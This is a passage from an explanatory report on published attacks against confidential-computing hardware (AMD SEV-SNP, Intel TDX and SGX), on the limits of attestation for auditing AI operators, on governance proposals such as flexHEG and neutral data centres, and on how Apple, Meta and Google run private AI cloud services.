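The earliest was RMPocalypse, named after the Reverse Map Table (RMP), which records memory permissions. *RMPocalypse* explains that different protections on the chip were not coordinated during startup, which left a gap that the hypervisor could use. SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* gives the flaw's number in the public catalogue of security flaws as CVE-2025-0033 and its severity score as 6.0 out of 10. AMD released fixes that October.

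Fabricked, an attack that appeared in April 2026, misdirects the security processor's memory traffic so that part of the table is never set up. The system still reports that SEV-SNP has started successfully, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. The researchers could then read and change any memory in the victim's virtual machine and forge attestation reports. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) assumes that the attacker controls the hypervisor and the BIOS.

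The next two attacks did not require control of the BIOS. *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) tricked the security processor into changing protected settings for the hypervisor. *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) made the security processor work from out-of-date copies of memory. Both papers report that their attacks succeeded every time on the two generations of AMD processors tested, Zen 4 and Zen 5.

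*Mior* (2026), published in November, describes another attack on the table of memory permissions. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus an add-on device such as a graphics card, which an AI server would usually contain anyway. The security processor seems to check that it has written the table correctly, but the attack passes these checks while leaving important protections unset. The Hacker News reports that the researchers tested one Zen 5 processor and succeeded in all 1,000 attempts to read and change a virtual machine's memory. The attack worked even though ciphertext hiding was switched on. The researchers think Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may also be vulnerable but had no suitable machine to test.

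The attackers in Fabricked, BreakFAST and Mior could switch a virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the host read and change its memory, even though the customer had forbidden debug mode. They could also make the security processor sign a false report. In the Mior test, the team copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's reports described the harmless software. The signature on such a report is genuine, so checking the certificates does not expose the forgery.

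*StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, demonstrated a more direct way to change a running program. Software on the host could alter a confidential virtual machine's stack pointer, a register that tracks where a program keeps its temporary data. This can make the program take the wrong path through its code after it has started correctly and its launch measurement is fixed. AMD's advisory, *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, lists fixes for several processors, some dated June and July 2025.

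#### Interposers that change what the processor reads

With physical access, an attacker can exploit the missing freshness guarantee. BadRAM (2024), an early example, used about $10 of equipment to make a memory module misreport its size. Two addresses then led to the same memory, so the host could reach protected data through the unprotected address. AMD added a check for this at startup.

Battering RAM, which De Meulemeester and other researchers published in September 2025, gets past such checks. Its interposer behaves normally during startup and begins to redirect memory traffic later. The device costs $50, according to The Hacker News. It worked against SGX and SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4, the previous generation of memory. AMD acknowledged in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that the method could compromise the secrecy and integrity of virtual machines, but said it would not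 release a fix because such attacks fall outside its published threat model (the list of attacks that a product is meant to resist).

Current servers use DDR5 memory, whose redesigned commands block the method Battering RAM uses. DDRop, published in September 2026, works on DDR5 by silently discarding selected writes, so the processor keeps using old data. The parts for one device cost $159 when De Meulemeester and colleagues bought enough for ten. That price excludes assembly and the research behind the design, though the team has released the design for anyone to use.

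DDRop affects TDX, Scalable SGX and SEV-SNP, and it was the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The attacker must control the host's BIOS and its operating system or hypervisor, and needs one brief visit to fit a device to the machine. The rest of the attack is done in software.

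On TDX, the team used DDRop to gain access to memory that only Intel's trusted firmware should control, with different results in the two integrity modes:

- In the default mode, they could read another customer's virtual machine and switch it into debug mode. They then restored the original settings, so the victim's attestation showed nothing unusual.
- In both modes, they could forge the measurement of a virtual machine that they had launched themselves. The TDX module then produced a valid report in which a machine with a backdoor appeared to be running trusted software.

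Cryptographic integrity does not prevent the forgery because the attacker's virtual machine uses its own key, and the check values only stop one machine from tampering with another's data. This mode still blocks the demonstrated ways of reading a genuine TEE's memory, which helps a customer who already has one and worries about intruders. It does not help someone who must decide from a report whether the machine is genuine.

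### Secrecy of the attestation key

DDRop and Mior produce false reports by corrupting what the hardware signs, so an attacker needs a compromised machine for each report. But an attacker who extracts the attestation key can sign reports on any computer, even one without a TEE.

Two attacks from October 2025 broke such systems by intercepting memory traffic. Seto and colleagues built *WireTap* (2025) from second-hand laboratory equipment for about $1,000. It recorded encrypted traffic between an Intel server processor and its DDR4 memory while the SGX program that holds the attestation key was signing. Because equal values produce equal ciphertexts, the team could work out the attestation key, even though the machine had all of Intel's updates. They then forged SGX reports that passed Intel's checks.

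Later that month, *TEE.fail* (Chuang et al., 2025) extended the approach to DDR5, again with equipment costing under $1,000. The attack extracted cryptographic keys from Intel TDX and from AMD SEV-SNP with ciphertext hiding switched on. According to the researchers, quoted in The Hacker News, these included attestation keys from "fully updated machines in trusted status". Ciphertext hiding didn't stop the attack because it prevents the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory but doesn't prevent an interposer from reading the same data off the memory bus.

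TEE.fail also affected the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, without needing a key from a GPU. An attacker with a stolen processor key can forge the report of the confidential virtual machine that the GPU depends on and present it with a genuine GPU report. A customer would then believe that an AI model was running under protection when the operator could read everything sent to it.

Earlier DDR5 interposers used for this eavesdropping were bulky and had to slow down the memory so that second-hand equipment could keep up, which an observer might notice. DDRop's board runs at full speed and is small enough to install in minutes. The theft needs to succeed only once. The machine can then return to normal, and the forged reports show no sign of the interposer.

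AMD responded to TEE.fail on the day it became public. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD confirmed that the researchers had compromised encrypted data, but said it planned no mitigation because "physical vector attacks are out of scope". Intel also treated WireTap and Battering RAM as out of scope, saying that its memory encryption was not meant to withstand an attacker with an interposer and that it did not plan to give either attack a CVE number.

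### The link between a report and a connection

A user may receive a genuine report about the wrong machine. Suppose a hospital connects to a server that an attacker controls. The server forwards the hospital's nonce to a real TEE elsewhere, obtains a fresh report, and sends it back. The signature, nonce and measurement are correct, but the hospital's records go to the attacker. This *relay attack* requires no flaw in the processor. The attacker only needs to be in the connection's path and have access to a genuine TEE running the expected software.

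Engineers try to prevent relays by binding the report to the connection. Most secure connections on the internet use the TLS protocol, in which the two sides agree on secret keys and the server proves its identity. In *attested TLS*, the server also sends an attestation report containing something specific to the connection, such as the server's public key. If the value in the report differs from the one the user sees, the user should refuse to continue.

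Sardar and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways of binding a report to a connection and found that none was enough to rule out relays. The public catalogue lists a flaw of this type as CVE-2026-33697. SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* suggests that the problem may be in the protocol itself, not just in one program.

A public key in the report helps only while the matching secret key stays inside the TEE. If the secret key has leaked, another server can use it to handle the connection while presenting the TEE's genuine report. Several attacks in this section could leak the key because they let a host read a virtual machine's memory. The software might also have received its key from outside the TEE, in which case a copy existed outside from the start.

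Unlike the missing freshness guarantee, this weakness is in a protocol, which engineers can replace with a software update. But they would first need a binding that works, and the user's software, the server and any service that checks reports for the user would all have to adopt it.

### What vendors patch and what they exclude

The table lists the main attacks on processors from 2025 and 2026, starting with those that need physical access. The dates given for AMD's fixes are when AMD released them, mostly to server makers, and don't cover chips for embedded systems.

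| Attack | Access and cost of parts | Affected in tests | What the attacker gained | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Physical, $50 | SGX, SEV-SNP (DDR4) | Reading and changing memory | AMD and Intel: out of scope |
| WireTap, October 2025 | Physical, about $1,000 | SGX (DDR4) | Attestation key | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical, under $1,000 | TDX, SEV-SNP (DDR5) | Attestation keys | AMD: no fix planned |
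| DDRop, September 2026 | One brief visit and host software, $159 | TDX, SGX, SEV-SNP (DDR5) | On TDX, memory contents and forged measurements | Researchers told Intel and AMD before publication |
| RMPocalypse, October 2025 | Hypervisor | SEV-SNP | Control of memory permissions | Fixed October 2025 |
| Fabricked, April 2026 | Hypervisor and BIOS | SEV-SNP (Zen 5) | Memory contents, forged reports | Fixed 26 November to 15 December 2025 |
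| BreakFAST, May 2026 | Hypervisor | SEV-SNP (Zen 4 and 5) | Memory contents, forged reports | AMD: in scope, advisory issued |
| Staleus, June 2026 | Hypervisor | SEV-SNP (Zen 4 and 5) | Reading and changing memory | Fixed 26 November to 15 December 2025 |
| Mior, November 2026 | Hypervisor, BIOS and an add-on device | SEV-SNP (Zen 5) | Memory contents, forged reports | Security firmware 12 August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
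| Skyfall, November 2026 | Hypervisor | SEV-SNP | Register contents, a disk key | Microcode 12 August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |

Because of their threat models, vendors generally patch attacks by the host's software and decline to patch attacks that need an interposer. AMD explicitly treats the hypervisor and the BIOS as untrusted, so it accepted Fabricked and the related attacks as flaws in its product. Its threat model does not cover someone with physical access to the memory. In the vendors' favour, most cloud customers mainly fear hackers and other tenants, and a data centre's locks and cameras make it harder to reach the hardware.

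De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect customers even from the cloud provider. They list three ways an interposer could get into a server: a technician or other insider could install it, someone could plant it while the server is in transit, or a government could compel access. An operator that owns its servers doesn't need any of these, since it can open the machines itself.

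AMD has made at least one exception, releasing firmware as an extra layer of defence against an attack that it says is also outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes the attack, which could let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor. AMD could respond this way because the weakness was in firmware.

When a patch exists, an outsider can check whether a machine has it. An AMD attestation report includes the version of the machine's security firmware, and AMD derives the attestation key partly from that version, so old firmware cannot sign reports as if it were new. For Fabricked, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the lowest version a verifier should accept for each type of server processor. This check cannot detect a key stolen using TEE.fail, since the key may come from a machine with the latest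 firmware.

Patches also take time to reach customers. Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025. AMD released the server fixes in November and December, but customers have to get them through a BIOS update from the company that made their server. AMD published its advisory on 14 April 2026, about eight months after it and the researchers knew that attestation reports from unpatched machines could be false.

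The advisories can understate the damage. AMD's scores for Fabricked and Staleus record a loss of integrity but no loss of confidentiality, although both research teams say they could read a victim's memory. In *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, AMD rates Staleus at only 4.0 out of 10 and says exploiting it depends on precise timing, but Schlüter and Shinde report a success rate of 100%. The Fabricked advisory describes the affected products as some chips based on Zen 5, but its list of fixes includes the older 7003, 8004 and 9004 series. A customer who relied on the summary might leave an older server unpatched.

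Fixing one of these flaws has not removed the others. The fix for Fabricked did not stop Mior, a separate attack that corrupts the same table. The security processor still has to exchange critical data with memory over connections that other software can influence, and researchers keep finding new ways to interfere with that exchange.

The larger number of published attacks on AMD does not show that Intel's design is safer. Schlüter and colleagues planned to examine both companies' products but turned to AMD because Intel's mechanism for checking these internal connections is proprietary and undocumented, while AMD publishes more of its code and documentation. Giersfeld and colleagues say that nobody has fully studied whether Intel's processors have a weakness like the one behind BreakFAST. Intel's TDX software has also had critical vulnerabilities. They were among more than 200 that Intel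 and AMD together disclosed in November 2026, and some of the fixes were still pending, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*.

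## Can an auditor rely on hardware that the audited party controls?

In a TEE, a cloud company runs the chip, a manufacturer such as Intel secures it, and a customer controls the data (*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier on Security, 2025). Vendors sold confidential computing to that customer, who picks the software and wants to stop the cloud company from reading the data. The cloud company could physically open its own servers, but it has little reason to, because customers who found out would leave.

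In an audit, the operator is the party under suspicion. It picks the software, wants the auditor to see a reassuring attestation, and often owns the servers, which gives it physical access to them. Intel's and AMD's guarantees exclude attacks that require physical access, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that this exclusion covers the TEE.fail attack.

An operator that rents its servers would find it harder to cheat, since it would need help from someone inside the cloud company. But the auditor usually can't tell from an attestation whether the operator rents or owns its servers. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attestation certifies what code is running but not where. For example, a bank may run its service in confidential virtual machines at a reputable cloud company, but its customers have no cryptographic way to confirm this.

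### What a forged report does to a negative claim

Attestation supports a negative claim only if the program that ran is *B*, the one the auditor reviewed. An operator that has stolen an attestation key can run a different program that copies patients' records to another server, and sign a report that identifies the program as *B*. The signature, certificates, nonce and measurement will all pass the auditor's checks. The auditor's review of *B* is still correct, but it doesn't apply to the program handling the records.

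The auditor would see the same evidence if the machine really were running *B*. As with the agent's log that omitted message *c*, the only sound verdict without other evidence is therefore "undecidable". A report signed with a leaked key cannot refute the claim either, because anyone else who has the key could forge a report that incriminates the operator.

A forged attestation report can also expose encrypted records. The hospital encrypts its records with the public key in the report, believing that only the TEE can decrypt them. An operator that forges the report can insert its own public key and then decrypt the records itself.

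Researchers have shown that such forgeries work against real systems, mostly blockchain networks that admit any machine with a valid attestation. The WireTap team used a forged report to join the test network of one such network, Secret Network, and received a secret seed meant only for trusted machines. The TEE.fail team forged a TDX report whose measurements were nonsense, and it still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. Both cases appear in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs. According to SecurityWeek, the WireTap researchers also used a stolen key and an altered SGX program to fake proofs of storage on Crust, a file storage network.

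### Reports accepted before a leak

Suppose an auditor collected a report every day in March and learns in October that researchers can extract keys from that type of processor. The auditor can date each report, because the machine must have signed it after the auditor chose the nonce and before the report arrived. If nobody had the key by then, the signature came from genuine hardware.

The auditor doesn't know whether or when someone took the key. An attack method may have existed before researchers published it, and an interposer leaves no mark in later reports. According to the forum post, extracting a key took under 45 minutes with WireTap and about 15 with TEE.fail. An operator who has had the server since delivery may have had the key from the first day. If the server was in someone else's locked data centre until June, the March reports are more reliable.

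Reports from the operator's own archive are weaker evidence, because anyone with the key can backdate a report unless an outsider received the original, or a commitment to it, when it was made.

Replacing the keys after a firmware fix helps only with later reports, because the auditor still can't tell which of the March reports were genuine. For March, the auditor needs evidence that never depended on the old keys, such as an independent gateway's records.

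### Remedies and the trust they require

According to *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it". The proposed remedies also move it, and most give someone new the power to deceive the auditor.

The easiest precaution is to refuse reports from machines with outdated firmware. Under Intel's setup guide for TDX, whoever verifies a report decides what to check, so a lax verifier can undo the benefit of a patch. This happened with PowerDVD, a program for playing Blu-ray discs that used SGX to hide the discs' decryption keys from the computer's owner. Its maker considered it impractical to require users to update their BIOS, so it accepted outdated machines. SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes how researchers extracted the attestation keys from one such machine and used them to get the disc keys. A stricter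 check would have excluded that machine, but TEE.fail showed that it would not stop an owner with an interposer.

#### Proof of location and ownership

Rezabek and colleagues designed a way to prove to the auditor that a machine is in a known data centre. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records what a server booted and signs the record. The cloud company certifies the TPM's key. A verifier accepts a machine only if its TDX report and its TPM record match, so an operator can't combine a report from a server in its own workshop with a TPM record from a genuine cloud machine. Rezabek and colleagues built a version on Intel servers at Google Cloud and proved that it works even if the host's software is malicious.

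The proof assumes that the data centre is honest about its hardware. Rezabek and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a cloud company that tampered with its own servers would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. That is plausible when the audited party is a start-up renting a few machines. The argument fails when the audited party owns the data centre, as Google and Microsoft do, because the proof would then rely on the honesty of the company being audited.

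Intel's draft specification *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a simpler statement of ownership, a signed document that ties a machine's identifier to a named owner. A key stolen from a server in someone's home would come with that server's identifier, which no cloud company has endorsed. An auditor can also use the document to spot a machine that belongs to the audited company.

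An endorsement is only as trustworthy as its signer, and the draft leaves the people who rely on endorsements to decide which signers to trust. The draft provides no way to revoke a single endorsement, and Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years by default. Bronk and colleagues recommend a factory reset when a machine is sold or transferred, because the reset gives the machine a new identifier. Without the reset, a server that a cloud company has sold could still count as the company's property years later.

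The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre equipment, describes how a data-centre operator can issue its own identity certificates for devices. Verifiers then check these certificates against the operator's root key instead of the manufacturer's. This may suit the operator's own security team, but an auditor who accepted these certificates would be taking the audited party's word for which devices are genuine.

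#### Seals, cameras and inspections

An auditor can also try to make sure that nobody opens the machine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware. It classes physical inspection as deployable today, while attestation good enough for governance still needs research. Ansari argues that the standard should be *tamper-evident* hardware, on which interference leaves traces, because nobody can promise hardware that resists every attack. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks declared nuclear material through accounting, inspections and remote surveillance.

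Someone who needs only a few minutes can tamper with a server between inspections, so seals and cameras have to protect it during that time. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, notes that the cameras must themselves be tamper-evident and that someone has to check them on site. The auditor must then trust the people who made, installed and checked the seals and cameras.

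A seal also can't show what happened before it was fitted. The operator could already have copied the server's key, and an inspector would still find the server intact. To rule this out, inspectors would have to follow the server from the factory, or seal it, have it reset, and then reject every report under its old identity. An auditor's right to enter the building is a legal question.

#### Hardware from several makers

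Using chips from several makers reduces dependence on any one of them, but how much this helps depends on the claim being checked. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that if several independent providers run the same computation, one honest provider is enough to expose a wrong result. Running the computation with several providers can therefore help verify which program produced an answer. But it also makes it harder to show that no data leaked, because the data could leak from any provider that holds it.

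To guard against a dishonest owner, the auditor needs machines with different owners, not just machines from different makers. DDRop worked on both Intel and AMD servers, so an operator that owns one of each could attack both.

### Hardware built for an untrustworthy owner

Since existing TEEs aren't designed to resist their owner, some researchers want chips that are. The best-known proposal is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, work commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. The design adds a second processor, the *guarantee processor*, to an AI chip and puts both in a secure enclosure.

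The guarantee processor sits on the path that data and instructions take to the AI chip, so it can act as the reference monitor that Anderson described in 1972. It can count the chip's operations, hash the training data, and refuse work that breaks a rule. If sensors detect someone opening the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and disables the chip. To forge reports, an owner would have to extract the key without setting off the sensors.

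Ammann and Dalrymple argue in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* that a three-year public programme costing about $30 million could produce a mature prototype for industry to take over. They don't expect companies to build it unprompted. They want the design to be open so that outsiders can look for backdoors, and they expect the hardware to support claims such as "the developer did not train this model on data about biological weapons."

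flexHEG's designers compare today's AI market to the market for used cars before the odometer, when buyers had to take the seller's word for how far a car had gone. But the seller keeps the car until the sale, and some sellers have turned the odometer back. flexHEG's enclosure is meant to prevent similar tampering, but it is one of the least developed parts of the design. Ansari classifies flexHEG as still needing research and cites its designers' warning that high physical security "could take several years". According to Ansari, nobody has published how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic went through the guarantee processor.

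Even a perfect flexHEG would cover only the chips that have one. The design is therefore better suited to checking claims about training large models, which requires thousands of specialized chips, than claims about where a file went.

### Is the approach workable?

Ammann and Dalrymple are among the optimists. Harack, Trager and colleagues are also optimistic, with conditions. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, they conclude that states could not verify rules about computations in data centres today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They expect inspectors to check the hardware and then monitor it continuously, rather than rely on attestation alone.

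Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, is more cautious. The essay comes from a technical governance fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, but doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's view. Gloria Z thinks AI governance can build on commercial products. Companies such as Apple and WhatsApp already let users' devices check attestations before sending private data to an AI model, and an auditor could request the same attestations.

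Gloria Z then lists the remaining gaps. The hypervisor on an attested machine could start a second virtual machine that bypasses all monitoring, and the first machine's attestation would not show it. Companies have little commercial reason to defend against an attacker as capable as a state. Above all, someone has to trust the few manufacturers that generate and certify the chips' keys, because anyone able to certify a key can produce a valid report for any software without owning a chip.

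Gloria Z nevertheless calls the security flaws "numerous and fixable" and sees no fundamental barrier. That seems right for future chips but is less reassuring for the servers already in data centres, because firmware updates can't fix their memory encryption.

Others would not accept attestations from unknown owners. The WireTap paper, as quoted in the forum post, says, "We recommend not allowing arbitrary entities to join as trusted nodes". According to the post, every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already had further admission checks or added them. The post also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google and thinks trying to remove the host from the list of trusted parties was a mistake. In her view, the technology is useful because it makes forcing a cloud company to hand over customers' data too expensive.

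The post recommends endorsements from cloud companies for now. One reader asked whether this meant that TEEs don't work and everyone should just trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author replied that TEEs fail specifically when an attacker has physical control of the machine, which a guarded data centre prevents, but conceded that a government with power over the company remains a threat.

An auditor can't apply the networks' rule directly, because a network can reject operators it doesn't know, but an auditor has to deal with the company under audit. The concern about custody still applies, so if the operator holds the machine, the auditor needs someone else to vouch that nobody has tampered with it.

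### When neither side trusts the other's chips

When one state audits a rival, it may distrust the chips' manufacturer as well as the party that holds the chips. Suppose China wants to check a claim by the United States about computations on Nvidia chips. The US government might compel Nvidia, an American company, to certify false keys. If the chips were Chinese, China could trust the keys when the chips left the factory, but the United States would have the machines and could extract the keys. The United States might also fear that the Chinese chips were spying on it.

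The attackers would also have far more money than the researchers who built interposers for under $1,000. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state may spend billions of dollars to subvert the checks. Publishing a chip's design helps only partly, because each side also has to know that the factory followed it. Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip, and the techniques that might do it would destroy the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists comparing a scanned chip with its published design as a problem that still needs research.

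Harack and colleagues' answer is a neutral data centre that both states build, inspect and guard together. It would work roughly like this:

1. While the inspected state's own data centre runs a computation, hardware there produces commitments to the data, the code and the model.
2. The inspected state later sends the encrypted originals to the neutral data centre.
3. Computers there confirm that the originals match the commitments and test whether the computation followed the rules. The other state can include secret tests of its own.
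4. Only the results leave the building.

The commitments could come from the confidential computing features of existing AI chips, but that would again mean relying on the manufacturer's key. They could also come from separate devices on the network. These can be much simpler than AI chips, so the two states could make them together in an older type of factory. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only months to build and deploy, but say the cost and difficulty of doing this at scale are unknown.

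Commitments cover only data that passes through the committing hardware. To support a negative claim, inspectors must also establish that data has no other route and that there is no undeclared data centre. States resist such searches because inspectors may learn military secrets. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security forces to attack him.

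One way to limit what a state could be hiding is to account for its computing power. If inspectors know how many chips there are, the undeclared work can't exceed

U = C − D,

where *C* is the most that the chips could have computed in the period and *D* is the work that inspectors have verified. Gloria Z gives an example with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second. If 1% of that capacity is unaccounted for, the hidden work amounts to 10^17 operations per second. It would reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in a treaty that MIRI has proposed, in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

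This kind of accounting can support the claim that a state did not secretly train a large model, if the inspectors' margin of error is small enough. Arms control has long worked with such margins. "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", US Secretary of State George Shultz told the Senate in 1988 about a missile treaty with the Soviet Union. A hospital that wants to know whether its records left the building can't use the same margin, because copying a file takes almost no computing power.

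## What can outsiders check about private AI services already in use?

Apple, Meta and Google each run an AI service that they say even they cannot see inside. All three use attestation, and outsiders have examined each to some extent.

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests from Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its phones and computers, when a task is too demanding for the device. Meta's Private Processing does similar work for WhatsApp, such as summarizing messages. Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper*, updated in October 2026, describes the goal as letting people share messages with the service without making them available to Meta, WhatsApp or anyone else. Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run Gemini models for features on Pixel phones. The launch announcement, *Private AI Compute*, promised that a user's data would be accessible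 to nobody else, "not even Google".

### One request to Private Cloud Compute

Suppose someone asks an iPhone to summarize a long email from a hospital, and the phone passes the job to Private Cloud Compute. In the design that Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes, the request goes through five steps, and each supports a different negative claim:

1. The phone contacts the service through a relay that another company runs, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. This supports the claim that Apple does not learn who is asking and so cannot single out one person's requests.
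2. Apple's servers, called nodes, present their attestations. The phone accepts a node only if its measurement matches a software release in a public transparency log. This supports the claim that no unpublished software handles the request.
3. The phone encrypts the request and makes the key available only to nodes that passed the check. This supports the claim that nobody between the phone and those nodes can read the email, including the Apple systems that route the traffic.
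4. A node decrypts the request and runs the model. Administrators have no way to log in to the node, and its logging software releases only fields that Apple approved in advance. This supports the claims that no employee sees the email and that no log carries it out.
5. The node sends its reply and deletes the request. When it restarts, it also discards the keys to its storage, so that anything left there becomes unreadable. This supports the claim that Apple keeps no copy.

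The phone can check only the node's software and the encryption. It gets no receipt for the deletion, and a receipt could not prove that every copy was gone. The evidence for deletion is indirect. The phone released the key only to published software, and researchers can examine that software to see what it does with a request afterwards.

The relay's protection depends on two companies not sharing information with each other. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* discusses the possibility that Apple and a relay operator could collude, since one of them knows where a request came from and the other knows which node received it.

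The log makes it hard for Apple to prepare a special version of the software for one user. To make phones accept a version that copied emails, Apple would have to list it publicly. Willison (2024), a software developer, thought this combination of enforcement and openness was the most impressive part of the design. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software behind an entry, and until then an auditor may have only its hash.

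Apple publishes the software image of every production release of Private Cloud Compute. It also offers source code for some components, under a licence that allows only analysis, according to AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe*. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that by late 2025 outsiders still could not fully reproduce Apple's builds from source. They can instead examine the image itself, since that is the program the phone accepts, but compiled code is much harder to read than source code.

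Researchers can run the images in a virtual version of a node, and Apple offers bounties of $50,000 to $1 million for serious flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection*. One researcher, Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, found a flaw in the software that sets up a node when it starts. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that an attacker who could supply a node's configuration could write files with full administrator rights and redirect the node's telemetry, including telemetry about the model's work, to an outside server. Apple paid $150,000 for the report, according to Amir's *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (2026).

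The flaw broke the guarantee that only approved fields leave a node. Checking the log would not have revealed the flaw, because the faulty software was Apple's own published release. But Selmanaj could find it only because Apple had published the software and given researchers a way to run it.

### Who vouches for the servers?

Apple designed the original service around its own chips. It makes the phone, the server and the processor, and it certifies the keys that the servers use to sign attestations. If Apple certified a key for a server that was secretly recording requests, phones would trust that server.

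No phone can detect this, so Apple uses a conventional audit. It commissioned the accounting firm Ernst & Young to examine its controls over the system that prepares nodes for service. Apple (2025) published the resulting report, which covers the year from 31 July 2024 to 31 July 2025. Even the most open of the three services therefore relies partly on accountants' tests of the company's procedures.

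In June 2026, Apple began running some of the most demanding requests on Google's cloud, using Intel processors with TDX, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, any component that could leak user data if compromised must have attestations from at least two independent vendors. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google machines in the service, so a phone doesn't have to trust a processor just because its certificate is genuine. Google Cloud describes the software on the host machines as open source.

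This arrangement partly answers the objection that the audited party holds the hardware. Apple makes the promise and controls the software, but Google holds the servers. Apple would need Google's help to fit an interposer. Google could open the machines alone, but would still have to defeat the other protections. But the two companies are business partners, and a regulator investigating both would want someone else to inspect the machines.

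Apple also says that it relies on more than confidential computing to stop attacks from outside the virtual machine. It publishes the software of the whole system, from firmware to applications, and keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input. Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, said that Apple had refused to lower its requirements for the move, according to Converge Digest. Apple said that the service would gradually reach its full set of protections over a summer preview period, so an auditor checking a claim about June would need to know which protections were already working then.

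### How the three services compare

| | Apple Private Cloud Compute | Meta Private Processing | Google Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published software | Every production image and some source code | Listed images; outsiders could not fully reproduce the builds in late 2025 | Hashes at launch, with no source code by late 2025; a fuller public record in September 2026 |
| Public log | Kept by Apple | Kept by Cloudflare | Kept by Google |
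| Who checks the server's attestation | The user's device | The user's device | Google's internal systems at launch; Google now says devices will be able to verify the software |
| Access for researchers | Virtual nodes, with live research nodes promised for Google's cloud | Published materials and commissioned audits | Only auditors whom Google admitted at launch; a wider invitation in September 2026 |
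| Bounties | $50,000 to $1 million | Meta's general bug bounty programme | Google announced in 2025 that it would extend its programme to the service |
| Hardware | Apple chips; since June 2026 also Intel, Nvidia and Google | AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs | AMD processors and Google's own AI chips |

Meta's choice of log keeper has an advantage over Apple's because Meta would need the cooperation of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, to tamper with the log. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) explains that Cloudflare maintains the log of signed server images and of hashes of the model's instructions, while another company, Fastly, runs the relay. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) requires that any attempt to weaken the protection either stop the system or become publicly discoverable.

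Google's service differed most from the others at launch, because the user's phone did not verify the server's attestation. The phone held a public key for the service. Inside Google, a central program called Borg Prime checked each server's attestation and decided which servers could have data decrypted with the matching secret key. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), consultants from the security company NCC Group, reviewed this design for Google in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* and concluded that it gave strong protection against a rogue employee. User data would stay protected "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides" otherwise. Google could remove that protection by having Borg Prime approve a server that secretly copied the data.

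That is a much weaker claim than "not even Google". The consultants considered this weakness unavoidable, since whoever builds a chip could design it to let them extract the data it processes. Cryptographic methods that compute on data without revealing it could in principle prevent this, but running a modern AI model requires millions to billions of times more computation than those methods can handle today.

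The argument about chips is sound, and it applies equally to Apple's own servers. But it does not explain why Google, rather than the user's device, had to check the software. Apple's phones do that check themselves, so to deceive users Apple would have to subvert the hardware or its certificates, or publish the malicious program. Google could have deceived its users by approving one server internally. At that time, only Google and auditors with access to its internal systems could tell whether it had.

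*Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google published a tamper-proof record of Private AI Compute's server software, an updated technical description and the results of an independent audit. Google says devices will be able to verify that the software is authentic before they send personal data.

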